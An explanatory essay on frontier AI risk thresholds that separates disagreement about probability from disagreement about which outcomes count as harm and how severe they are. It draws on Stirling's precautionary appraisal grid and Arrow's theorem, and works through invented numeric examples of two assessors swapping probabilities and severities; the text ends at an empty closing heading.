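# Disagreement over what counts as harm, as distinct from uncertainty about probability, in frontier AI risk thresholds

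## What is an AI risk threshold, and where can people disagree about one?

An AI risk threshold is a stated level of risk, defined by the probability and severity of harm, above which a company or government will not accept the development or release of an AI system. The idea comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long set numerical limits on risk to the public. It now appears in the policies and laws that govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People usually have large-scale dangers in mind, such as an AI system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, helps criminals attack a power grid, or escapes human control.

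People may reject someone else's threshold because they expect different outcomes, or because they expect the same outcomes but disagree about which ones count as harm or how bad they are. Better evidence can narrow the first kind of disagreement but may do nothing to narrow the second. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to express both by saying "that threshold is too high".

### Frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

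The systems that count as frontier AI change as newer models are released. In mid-2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Developers try to keep up by publishing safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will add as their models improve. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the earliest. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

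The term "intolerable" risk in these documents goes back to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reports that 16 companies agreed to say when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The text of the commitments, which the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces, let companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

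That freedom produced several kinds of threshold. For a risk threshold in the strict sense, Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have set specific numbers. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator calls the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

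A capability threshold is a stated model ability that triggers safeguards and stands in for a risk threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens, which may pose an unacceptable risk to society. A compute threshold is even cruder, because it is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such a figure only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look. They also warn that the terms are used inconsistently, since OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds"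 for what they define as capability thresholds.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer might claim that its chatbot gives novices no useful help in making a pathogen, and support the claim with trials with novices, tests of the safeguards and an account of who has access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers want safety cases to also show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as the system is in use. Such a case presupposes a risk threshold, because someone must first have decided what level is acceptable.

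### The better idea and the handier tool

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, think that of the two main kinds of threshold, risk thresholds are more principled and capability thresholds are, for now, more usable. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern harm to society, which is what people care about. A capability is only a proxy for that harm, because the damage also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Risk thresholds can also put different dangers into one unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not spend heavily on one danger while tolerating a larger one. And a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, after seeing an unwelcome estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

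Risk is hard to estimate. Past incidents provide little data, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. The worst events are rare, and some may be of a kind nobody has thought of. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A firm limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Tests of what a model can do have problems too, but their results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

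So the authors recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed that threshold unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on for day-to-day decisions. Until risk estimates improve, the authors want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

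Even with better estimates, somebody still has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues say this choice involves normative trade-offs, including how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and whether to err on the side of caution when the estimates are uncertain. These trade-offs raise further questions, such as how much to value a human life or future generations. To choose a limit systematically, maritime regulators calculated how much benefit society seems to demand per death in aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since many of its benefits, such as scientific advances, may never appear in any company's revenue. They also observe that companies already make these trade-offs implicitly when they decide to develop and deploy AI.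 The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, agrees that risk thresholds require "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs".

Those discussions have made little progress. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone, but they reached no consensus on how to justify any specific threshold. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still found developers relying on capability thresholds to decide what risk to accept, often without the safety margin (extra room for error) that regulatory documents call for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says five leading companies have fuller frameworks than before, but that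 these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". In September Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or capability-based, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

A company can put a number on severity and still leave its risk threshold incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 0% on whether it expresses risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. The company had specified how much death and economic damage it regarded as severe, but not a probability. Without both, nobody can determine whether a given system is over the limit.

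### The threshold as a formula

The simplest complete threshold looks like this:

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ ≤ T

Each term stands for one possible bad outcome over a stated period. The probability of the outcome is p, its severity is v, and T is the limit on the total. People can disagree about which outcomes to list and about the values of p, v and T.

People can disagree first about which outcomes to count, because an outcome left off the list has no effect on the total. Koessler and colleagues discuss a rule under which only direct effects count. Deaths from an attack by someone using the model would be included, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. A time limit also shortens the list. If a threshold covers 12 months, it excludes harm from a weapon that takes several years to build. The choice of baseline, the state of the world against which a change counts as harm, also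 narrows what is included. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, with one that moves as other companies release their models. With a moving baseline, each new model may add only a little risk while the total rises.

A longer list also calls for a different T. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. When they combined these hazards under one limit, they set it at 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the old three.

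Disagreement about p, the probability of harm, is the most familiar kind. Two experts may agree that an engineered epidemic would be terrible but differ a hundredfold on its likelihood. Tests of a model do not resolve this by themselves because, as Jackson and colleagues stress, they show that an ability exists but not how probable or severe the resulting harm would be.

To see how v affects the total, suppose an official is assessing a model with two bad outcomes in the coming year: a 2% chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The official measures severity in deaths and counts every $10 million of damage as one death. The cyberattack then has a severity of 100 and contributes 2 to the total. The epidemic contributes 1. The total is 3, and T is 5, so the model passes. A colleague accepts the same probabilities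 and the same T but counts every $1 million of damage as one death, perhaps because losses on that scale harm hospitals and wages. The cyberattack now contributes 20, the total is 21, and the model fails.

Even people who count only deaths have to choose how much worse a larger accident is. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that caps the yearly probability of an accident at 1 in 100,000 if it kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million if it kills 100, and 1 in a billion if it kills 1,000. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. In the formula, v therefore grows with the square of the number of deaths, so one accident that kills 100 people is ten times as bad as ten accidents that kill 10 each. Someone who gives every death the same weight, however many people die in the same accident, would write a different rule from the same data.

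T has no meaning apart from v, just as a limit of 5 has no meaning without a unit such as deaths. If the official multiplies every severity and T by 10, the same systems pass and fail as before. A person who thinks all the outcomes are twice as bad will therefore reach the same verdicts as a person who thinks them no worse but will tolerate half as much. But changing the severity of one outcome relative to another can change which of two systems looks more dangerous, and no adjustment of T can do that.

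Real limits show how hard it can be to separate the two. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a yearly probability of one in a million is acceptable under a UK limit for transporting dangerous substances, while one in a billion is unacceptable under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, and their benefits may too. But these figures alone don't show whether the Swiss authorities consider such an accident worse or are simply less willing to run the risk.

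In the literature on precautionary appraisal, disputes over p count as uncertainty, and disputes over the list or v count as ambiguity. T is also a value judgement, but it is more about how much harm to accept than about what counts as harm.

Not everyone would accept the formula. Ziosi and colleagues describe weighted sums as an established way of combining risks, but note that economic damage, deaths, loss of public trust and violations of rights may seem impossible to add up. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds lean towards an ethics of overall welfare, whereas some other tests of acceptable risk depend on, for example, whether the people affected have consented. The formula still helps to locate these objections, because someone who raises them is in effect refusing to give one of the outcomes a v that other outcomes could outweigh.

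### What a capability threshold leaves out of sight

The Frontier Model Forum's example describes only a model's ability to give clear instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The wording leaves out which outcomes the developer had in mind (presumably deaths, but perhaps also economic damage or panic), how likely it thought they were, how bad they would be, and how much of that risk it would accept. All four choices went into the threshold, since without them the developer would have had no reason to draw the line at that ability rather than a lesser one. But it may not have made them very deliberately. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely it was to do so.

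People can therefore agree on the same capability threshold for incompatible reasons. One supporter may think attacks are likely but accept a fair amount of risk, while another may think attacks are very unlikely but accept almost no risk of mass death. If intelligence agencies then report that hardly anyone is trying to build such weapons, the first supporter has a reason to loosen the threshold. The second does not, because they already believed this.

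The four kinds of disagreement are also common outside AI. Suppose a couple is thinking of getting a dog. She counts barking that would disturb the neighbours as a harm, and he considers it irrelevant. They also disagree about how likely a particular breed is to bite, which a vet might be able to tell them. Even if they settle both points, they may weigh the harms differently. If he dreads vet's bills more than ruined furniture and she dreads the furniture more, he will prefer a healthy dog that chews and she will prefer a placid one with bad hips. They may also agree on all of this and rank every dog in the shelter in the same order, but still disagree about whether to get one. She would take the dog at the top of the list, and he would rather have no dog.

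## How does precautionary appraisal distinguish ambiguity from uncertainty?

In precautionary appraisal, uncertainty is doubt about probabilities, while ambiguity is disagreement about what counts as harm, and how much. The distinction comes mainly from Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, who uses it to defend the precautionary principle. He has worked on standards for toxic substances and took part in a British government review of genetically modified crops.

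The precautionary principle grew out of environmental policy in the 1970s and 1980s, particularly in Germany. Its most widely accepted version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

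Principle 15 mentions only missing scientific knowledge, but anyone who applies it must also decide what counts as "serious" and what counts as "damage". Stirling (2003), in *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal*, asks how likely something must be before it is a threat and by what criteria damage is serious. Other accounts leave out the second question. *The Idea of Precaution*, an ethical study of biotechnology regulation, defines a precautionary situation as one in which damage could occur but people know little about its probability.

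### The four cells

Standard risk assessment combines probability and severity, the p and v of the threshold formula. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, uses them as the axes of a grid. Its four cells depend on whether knowledge of the likelihoods is problematic and whether knowledge of the outcomes is. The examples in the table are Stirling's.

| | Outcomes not problematic | Outcomes problematic |
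|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods not problematic** | Risk: routine floods, transport safety, known diseases | Ambiguity: effects of energy sources, the concept of harm from GM crops |
| **Likelihoods problematic** | Uncertainty: many carcinogens, floods under climate change | Ignorance: CFCs and the ozone hole, BSE ("mad cow disease"), chemicals that disrupt hormones |

A river that floods every few years is a case of risk. Decades of records show how often the water reaches a given height, and everyone agrees that a flooded house is a loss. Stirling accepts the usual tools here, such as probabilistic risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, and thinks they can also work for airline safety statistics and consumer products in normal use.

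Climate change makes the same river a case of uncertainty. The possible losses have not changed, but the old records no longer show how often to expect them. A new infectious disease poses a similar problem, because everybody understands what a death toll measures but nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities to the possible tolls. In *Looking to the Future of Food Governance*, a talk to the European Food Safety Authority, Stirling (2015) proposes two methods for such cases. Interval analysis uses ranges instead of single figures, and sensitivity testing changes an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. He also wants regulators to settle openly who has to supply the evidence and how strong it must be.

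To illustrate ambiguity, suppose engineers agree that a restored flood plain will be under water one spring in five. A farmer sees ruined pasture and a birdwatcher sees a wetland, and more river gauges will not resolve their disagreement. Stirling's methods for ambiguity bring out the differences between people's views. They include deliberation among those affected, Q-method, backcasting and multicriteria mapping. In Q-method, participants sort statements by how far they agree with them so that analysts can look for shared viewpoints. Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there. Multicriteria mapping records how each person's ranking of the options depends on their own criteria and weights.

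Ignorance is harder to plan for. For decades, nobody considered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in fridges and spray cans, might damage the ozone layer, so the regulators' mistake went beyond underestimating a probability. Since a model cannot include what nobody has thought of, Stirling recommends monitoring and research, along with a mix of options that are flexible and easy to reverse.

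A precise number can make uncertainty look like risk. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling writes that the models behind nuclear regulation put a large release of radioactivity from a given reactor at less than once in a million years. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, he puts the observed rate at about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or roughly one release every ten years across some 400 reactors. Four events are too few to give a reliable rate, and the three at Fukushima had a common cause. But counting those three as one event only halves the rate, which is still more than a hundred times what the models implied. The error was about probability rather than what counts as harm, since both sides of the nuclear debate agreed that a meltdown was bad.

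### Contradictory certainties

Stirling traces ambiguity to "contradictory certainties", a phrase he takes from earlier writers. The people in such a dispute may have no doubts. For example, villagers and city residents might know all the same facts about a dam that flooded a valley 30 years ago. The villagers, who had to leave, could be certain that it did great harm because it destroyed the place where their families had always lived, while the city residents could be certain that it did great good because it gave them cheap, clean electricity.

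*Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) distinguishes ambiguity from uncertainty on the grounds that ambiguity can persist after the outcome has occurred. Once a dam has caused flooding, for example, the probability of that flooding is 1, but the villagers and the city can still disagree about whether it counts as harm. Some factual disputes also persist in hindsight. The villagers and the city may also argue about whether the dam caused a later fall in fish stocks, but that dispute is about causes, so evidence bears on it.

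Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, praises Stirling's paper in *Review of "The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal"* (Renn, 2003). But he blurs this point by summarising ambiguity as a condition in which scientists know the probability distribution but the extent of the damage is unclear. That could also describe a flood that is sure to come but whose depth nobody can predict, a problem that better forecasting might solve. On Stirling's account, doubt about the depth belongs under risk or uncertainty, while ambiguity arises when people agree about the depth but still disagree about the damage.

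Stirling argues that such disagreements may persist over how to select, partition, bound, measure, prioritise, interpret and aggregate benefits or harms. Electricity supply, which he often uses as an example, can illustrate them.

Selecting means deciding which effects to consider. Depending on the type, a power station may emit greenhouse gases, leave radioactive waste, erode soil, make noise or spoil a view. An assessor who counts only human deaths excludes most of these effects before the assessment begins.

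Partitioning means dividing the effects into categories. Nuclear waste can expose both the workers who handle it and the people who live nearby to radiation. If an assessor adds the two doses together, a plan that spares the neighbours by exposing the workers will look neutral. Keeping separate totals makes it clear that the plan trades one group's exposure for the other's.

Bounding determines how far an assessment extends in time, in space and along the supply chain. Manufacturers of electrical equipment once used PCBs, a family of toxic and long-lasting chemicals, assuming the equipment would contain them, but the chemicals escaped when owners took the equipment out of service. An assessment that stops at the end of the equipment's working life will therefore find less harm than one that also covers disposal.

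People who agree on the list and its limits can still disagree about how to measure harm. A lung disease that disables thousands of people but kills very few adds little to a count of deaths, yet it may dominate a count of days spent ill. The assessor then has to prioritise, deciding how much each kind of harm matters. Stirling's examples include harm to adults or children, to workers or citizens, and to present or future generations. Someone who gives future generations full weight will judge long-lived nuclear waste more harshly than someone who discounts them.

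Interpretation concerns what a change means. Two neighbours can agree on a wind turbine's height and noise, while one sees an eyesore and the other a welcome sign of clean power.

Aggregating means combining all this into an overall judgement. Coal smoke may shorten a great many lives by a few months each, while a reactor accident may force the residents of one district to leave their homes for good. To say which technology is worse, somebody has to put both harms on one scale. Stirling reports a comparison, across eight ways of generating electricity, of 63 studies that used money as the scale. Results for any one technology varied by several orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that even the ranking was unclear. He offers this as evidence of ambiguity, but the spread alone does not show how much of it came from values, because the studies could also have differed in their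 accident probabilities or their models of disease.

### Arrow's theorem

Stirling supports his case against a single total with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society. Arrow considered four conditions that such a rule should meet:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people start with.
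- If everyone ranks A above B, so does society.
- Society's order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, and not on what they think of C.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

He proved that no rule can meet all four.

Suppose a doctor, an engineer and a farmer rank three harms by majority vote. The doctor ranks air pollution worst, then a nuclear accident, then a drowned valley. The engineer's order is accident, valley, pollution, and the farmer's is valley, pollution, accident. The doctor and the farmer put pollution above the accident, the doctor and the engineer put the accident above the valley, and the engineer and the farmer put the valley above pollution. The majority ranking is therefore circular, and no harm comes out worst. A points system avoids the circle but breaks the third condition, since a voter can change the group's order of pollution and the accident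 by moving the valley up or down.

Arrow's theorem undermines a regulator's claim that its severity scale neutrally combines the public's rankings of harms. The rule it used to combine them gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and another regulator could reasonably have given up a different one and reached a different scale from the same rankings.

Stirling draws stronger conclusions from Arrow's theorem than it supports. He calls the pursuit of a single aggregated preference function "deeply irrational" and the idea of one definitive "sound scientific" answer a contradiction in terms. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but in practice people's rankings may be similar enough for majority voting to work well. An individual can still hold a consistent ranking, and a legislature can still adopt one and defend it openly. The theorem also does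 not imply that all rankings are equally good.

Arrow's theorem also uses only the order in which people rank things. Rankings alone do not distinguish someone who is nearly indifferent between two harms from someone who would be ruined by one of them. A rule that compared how strongly people care, for example by adding up gains and losses in welfare, might escape Arrow's result. Stirling replies that even the most optimistic supporters of rational choice theory accept that there is no effective way to compare the intensity of different people's preferences. That claim is more open to dispute than the theorem, because cost-benefit analysts routinely make such comparisons by asking how much people would pay, although this gives richer people more influence. Whether that method is fair is itself a value judgement, so Stirling's broader point has some merit even where Arrow's proof does not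 apply.

### Other meanings of the same words

Stirling's sense of "uncertainty" goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. In 1921 Knight used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure. Many engineers and statisticians now use "uncertainty" for both the measurable and unmeasurable kinds, so they call an estimate with a well-founded margin of error "uncertain", though Stirling would class it as risk.

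"Ambiguity" causes more trouble, because economists commonly use it for what Stirling calls uncertainty. Their usage owes much to Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described bets on balls drawn from urns. In one version, the first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while the second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to pick. As Johansen and Rausand recount in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* (2014), Ellsberg tied ambiguity to the quality of the information behind an estimate of likelihood, including how much there is and how consistent it is. But both urns offer the same cash prize, and nobody disputes that winning it is good. An economist who reads that a risk is "ambiguous" may therefore look for better probabilities when the writer meant that people disagree about what counts as harm.

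The International Risk Governance Council's (IRGC) position is closer to Stirling's. A team under Renn developed the council's framework for handling risks, which IRGC (2017) traces to a 2005 white paper. According to Johansen and Rausand, the council separates interpretative ambiguity, in which people read the same results differently, from normative ambiguity, in which they disagree about whether a risk is tolerable. Suppose night flights wake the people near an airport twice a night. If the residents call this a harm and the airline calls it a minor nuisance, the ambiguity is interpretative. If both call it a harm but disagree about whether the residents should have to bear it for passengers who live elsewhere, the ambiguity is normative. In the formula, interpretative ambiguity concerns the list of outcomes and v, while normative ambiguity can also involve T, the amount of harm that people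 will accept.

Johansen and Rausand, two Norwegian engineering researchers, find the council's distinction hard to draw because one kind of ambiguity can cause the other. They propose defining ambiguity more widely, as multiple interpretations of the basis, content or implications of information about risk. This suits an engineer who wants to catch every misunderstanding in a report, but it puts a badly worded sentence, which a glossary might fix, in the same class as a conflict of values, which a glossary would do little to resolve.

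The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses different terms. His "uncertainty of values" concerns which values should guide a decision, and his "uncertainty of demarcation" concerns what the decision covers, including which options are open. Stirling's ambiguity overlaps with both, since prioritising one harm over another is a question of values, while selecting and bounding harms is closer to demarcation.

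### Can one always assign a probability?

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, see no need for a separate cell for uncertainty. Someone with no past cases to count can still say what odds they would bet at, and those odds imply a probability. Stirling quotes the simplest form of the claim, that "it is always possible to obtain a probability". *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) reports a stronger claim, that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. One common argument for this is that a person whose odds break the rules of probability could accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

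Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but denies that doing so can yield one objective figure, since well-informed people will assign different probabilities and the evidence does not single out any of them. Calculation may then "serve, not drive" an assessment. Stirling and colleagues add that some probability theorists recognise conditions in which probabilities, objectively speaking, "do not exist". Stirling credits those words to Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesianism. De Finetti's view gives the claim awkward support, because he thought that no probabilities exist objectively, even for a coin, and concluded that all of them are degrees of belief.

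The reply works against an official who presents one number as the finding of science, but it has less force against a careful Bayesian who would publish every expert's probability and show how the decision changes with each. Stirling could accept much of that procedure, since he recommends sensitivity testing himself. Their remaining disagreement is largely over a practical worry that the caveats will be lost when the analyst reports a number to the minister.

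Ambiguity would survive even if the Bayesians were right about everything. Bayesian decision theory needs a utility for each outcome as well as a probability, and although it requires a person's utilities to be consistent, it leaves their content to the person. Two perfect Bayesians could therefore share every probability and still make opposite choices. Risk assessors meet the same problem when they write a loss function, a formula for how bad a given change would be. Stirling and colleagues observe that this is fairly easy for money or human health but much more open to dispute for an ecosystem. (Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral views themselves, to deal with what they call moral uncertainty, but people can disagree about those probabilities too.)

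### Is precaution arbitrary or unscientific?

Stirling lists several critics of the precautionary principle. Marchant calls it "arbitrary & capricious", Graham calls it "dangerous", and Sunstein considers the quest for zero risk irrational. The charge of arbitrariness starts from the undefined words in Principle 15. If nobody has defined "serious", a government can apply the principle to products it dislikes, such as foreign imports, and ignore similar dangers at home. Critics also call precaution unscientific because it openly favors health and the environment, whereas, in their view, risk assessment follows the evidence.

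Stirling answers the first charge, that the precautionary principle is vague, by denying that it is a complete decision rule. Legal principles such as proportionality are equally vague until someone supplies methods for applying them, but lawyers do not discard them. He concedes that governments sometimes use precaution selectively, and calls it illegitimate to apply it to one option but not to the alternatives, including business as usual. For example, a regulator who applies precaution to a new pesticide must apply it equally to the old one that farmers would otherwise keep using.

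He answers the second charge by pointing out that risk assessors also make value judgements when they set a level of protection or weigh one kind of harm against another. Precaution brings these judgements into the open, which he thinks makes it more accountable. It also does not have to end in a ban, since regulators can respond with labels, monitoring or liability rules.

The reply about values is convincing, because even the simplest risk threshold needs a v and a T. The reply about arbitrariness is only partly convincing. In his 2003 review, Renn judged that Stirling had addressed that problem indirectly, by recommending ways to make the procedure predictable without determining the result. Luján and Todt, in *Precaution*, likewise note that the precautionary principle leaves room for discretion and can justify very different decisions, including decisions not to regulate. A predictable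 procedure may be little help to a company that wants to know whether its product will be legal next year.

Philosophers who try to turn precaution into a decision rule run into impossibility results of their own. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves several for two plausible formulations of the principle, illustrating how hard it is to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart) extends earlier results by Martin Peterson to cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain and to cases where values cannot be compared. Some defenders of precaution had hoped these cases would be exempt. Stirling avoids these proofs because he treats precaution as a way of appraising options rather than a decision rule. But if he faults risk assessors for failing to deliver a uniquely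 right answer, he cannot also offer precaution as a means of finding one.

### Why the cells overlap

Stirling describes the grid as a heuristic, not a taxonomy. Its four conditions are ideal types that typically occur together, and he cares more that regulators recognise them than what they call them. Radioactive waste involves all four. Assessors may have good figures for transport accidents, which is a matter of risk. They face uncertainty about how rock and steel will behave over many thousands of years, because they have no firm probabilities for it. There is ambiguity because people disagree about how to balance workers' exposure against the public's, and about whether phasing out nuclear power counts as an option for managing waste. There is also ignorance, because over so long a period something may happen that nobody has imagined.

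The two axes are also less independent than they look in the drawing. Nobody can estimate the probability of "a serious accident" at a waste store without first deciding what counts as serious. The probability may be very low if only deaths count, and it rises if a permanent evacuation also counts, although nothing about the store has changed. Two experts who give different probabilities may therefore agree entirely about the engineering.

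Johansen and Rausand raise a related objection. They argue that by setting ambiguity apart, Stirling implies that a risk in other situations has only one, objective description, which much research on risk contradicts. Stirling's partial answer is that the cells describe how people regard their knowledge, which is inherently subjective. But then people can also disagree about which cell they are in. A seed company may see a new crop as a case of risk, with known hazards and adequate data, while its opponents see ambiguity and ignorance. The grid contains no rule for deciding between them.

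## How can one tell which kind of disagreement a dispute turns on?

The basic test is to ask whether the dispute would end if both sides accepted the same probabilities. If so, it is about uncertainty; if not, it is at least partly about valuation, meaning whether an outcome is harmful and how much it weighs against other outcomes.

Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who wrote about ethics in the 1940s, made much the same distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes as one between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to an Oxford University Press summary of one of his essays, he thought that ethical arguments usually involve both, and that science can normally settle the disagreements in belief. Settling those can also change attitudes, since someone who learns that a pesticide kills bees may stop liking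 it, but it does not always resolve disagreements in attitude. Attitudes also determine which facts are relevant, since people will argue about how many bees the pesticide kills only if some of them mind bees dying.

Mistaking one kind of dispute for the other wastes effort. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, an article in *Psychological Science*, attributes "wasted knowledge and unnecessary dispute" to the failure to separate fact from value. For example, a company might spend a year measuring its chatbot's persuasiveness to answer a critic who already accepted its estimate but thinks persuasion by machines is worse than the company does.

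### Swapping the numbers

An analyst can run the test with the threshold formula by putting one side's probabilities into the other side's sum, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. The analyst then does the same with the severities.

In an invented example, two assessors, A and B, must decide whether a company may release a model. Both use a limit T of 1.5, and both consider the same two possible outcomes for the coming year, a mass-casualty attack and large-scale manipulation of the public. A puts the probability of an attack at 0.001 and of manipulation at 0.10. A assigns a severity of 500 to the attack but 0 to manipulation, because A thinks adults are responsible for what they choose to believe. A's total is 0.001 × 500 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.5, which is below T, so A accepts the release.

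B thinks an attack is twice as likely, at 0.002, but agrees that its severity is 500 and that the probability of manipulation is 0.10. B rates the severity of manipulation at 20. B's total is 3.0, with 1.0 from the attack and 2.0 from manipulation, and B rejects the release.

The swaps show that the dispute between A and B is not about terrorism, even though an attack is the only outcome whose probability they disagree on.

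| | With A's severities (500, 0) | With B's severities (500, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| **With A's probabilities (0.001, 0.10)** | 0.5: accept | 2.5: reject |
| **With B's probabilities (0.002, 0.10)** | 1.0: accept | 3.0: reject |

If A adopts B's probabilities, A's total rises to 1.0 and A still accepts, but adopting B's severities raises it to 2.5 and A rejects. With A's probabilities, B's total is still over the limit at 2.5, while A's severities bring it down to 1.0. The dispute is about valuation, since only swapping the severities changes either side's decision.

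New evidence could still lead both assessors to the same verdict. If studies convinced them that the probability of manipulation was only 0.02, B's total would fall to 1.4 and B would accept the release. They would still disagree about how bad manipulation is, but it would be too unlikely to affect the verdict. If they instead learned that the probability of an attack was 0.004, the attack alone would contribute 2.0 and both would reject the release. The basic test is therefore slightly too loose, because there will often be some set of probabilities on which two people with different values would reach the same verdict. The swap avoids this problem by using only the probabilities that one side or the other actually holds.

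The calculation also needs a common scale. If B had doubled every severity and the limit T, anyone who put B's severities into A's sum without adjusting the limit would find a large disagreement that did not exist. A and B avoid this problem because they share a limit and agree that an attack counts for 500. If they shared the severities but had different limits, neither swap would settle the dispute, and they would need to swap the limits too.

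### When beliefs and values both differ

Now suppose B also puts the probability of manipulation at 0.20, twice A's estimate. Manipulation then contributes 4.0 to B's total, which rises to 5.0. The gap between the assessors is now 4.5.

Giving A only B's probabilities still raises A's total by 0.5, from the higher estimate of an attack. Giving A only B's severities still raises it by 2.0. Together these account for 2.5 of the gap. The other 2.0 appears only when A takes on both, and it equals the difference in the probability of manipulation multiplied by the difference in its severity: 0.10 × 20. In general, the gap is the sum, over all the outcomes, of three parts:

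(difference in p × A's v) + (A's p × difference in v) + (difference in p × difference in v)

The last part, the interaction, can't be attributed to either factor alone. A carpet that measures 3 metres by 5 is 9 square metres larger than one that measures 2 metres by 3. Adding only the extra metre of width to the small carpet would add 3 square metres, and adding only the extra 2 metres of length would add 4. The remaining 2 square metres are a corner that exists only because the larger carpet is both wider and longer, so there is no point in arguing about whether the corner is due to the width or the length.

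People can make the interaction look like either kind of disagreement by choosing the order of the swaps. If A adopts B's probabilities first, they add only 0.5 and the severities then add 4.0, so A could say that almost the whole dispute is about values. If A adopts B's severities first, they add 2.0 and the probabilities then add 2.5, so B could say that more than half of it is about facts. Both calculations are correct. An analyst could split the interaction equally, which would assign 1.5 to the probabilities and 3.0 to the severities, but that split is a convention, not a finding about A and B. It is more informative to report all three parts separately, with 0.5 for the probabilities, 2.0 for the severities and 2.0 for the interaction.

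With a limit of 1.5, the interaction does not affect the diagnosis, because adopting B's severities would still change A's verdict and adopting B's probabilities would not. With a limit of 3, it does affect the diagnosis. A would accept the release after adopting either B's probabilities (1.0) or B's severities (2.5), and would reject it only after adopting both (5.0). B would accept it after adopting either A's probabilities or A's severities. Agreement on probabilities would therefore end the dispute if they agreed on A's but not if they agreed on B's, so neither label fits by itself.

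### Agreement for opposite reasons

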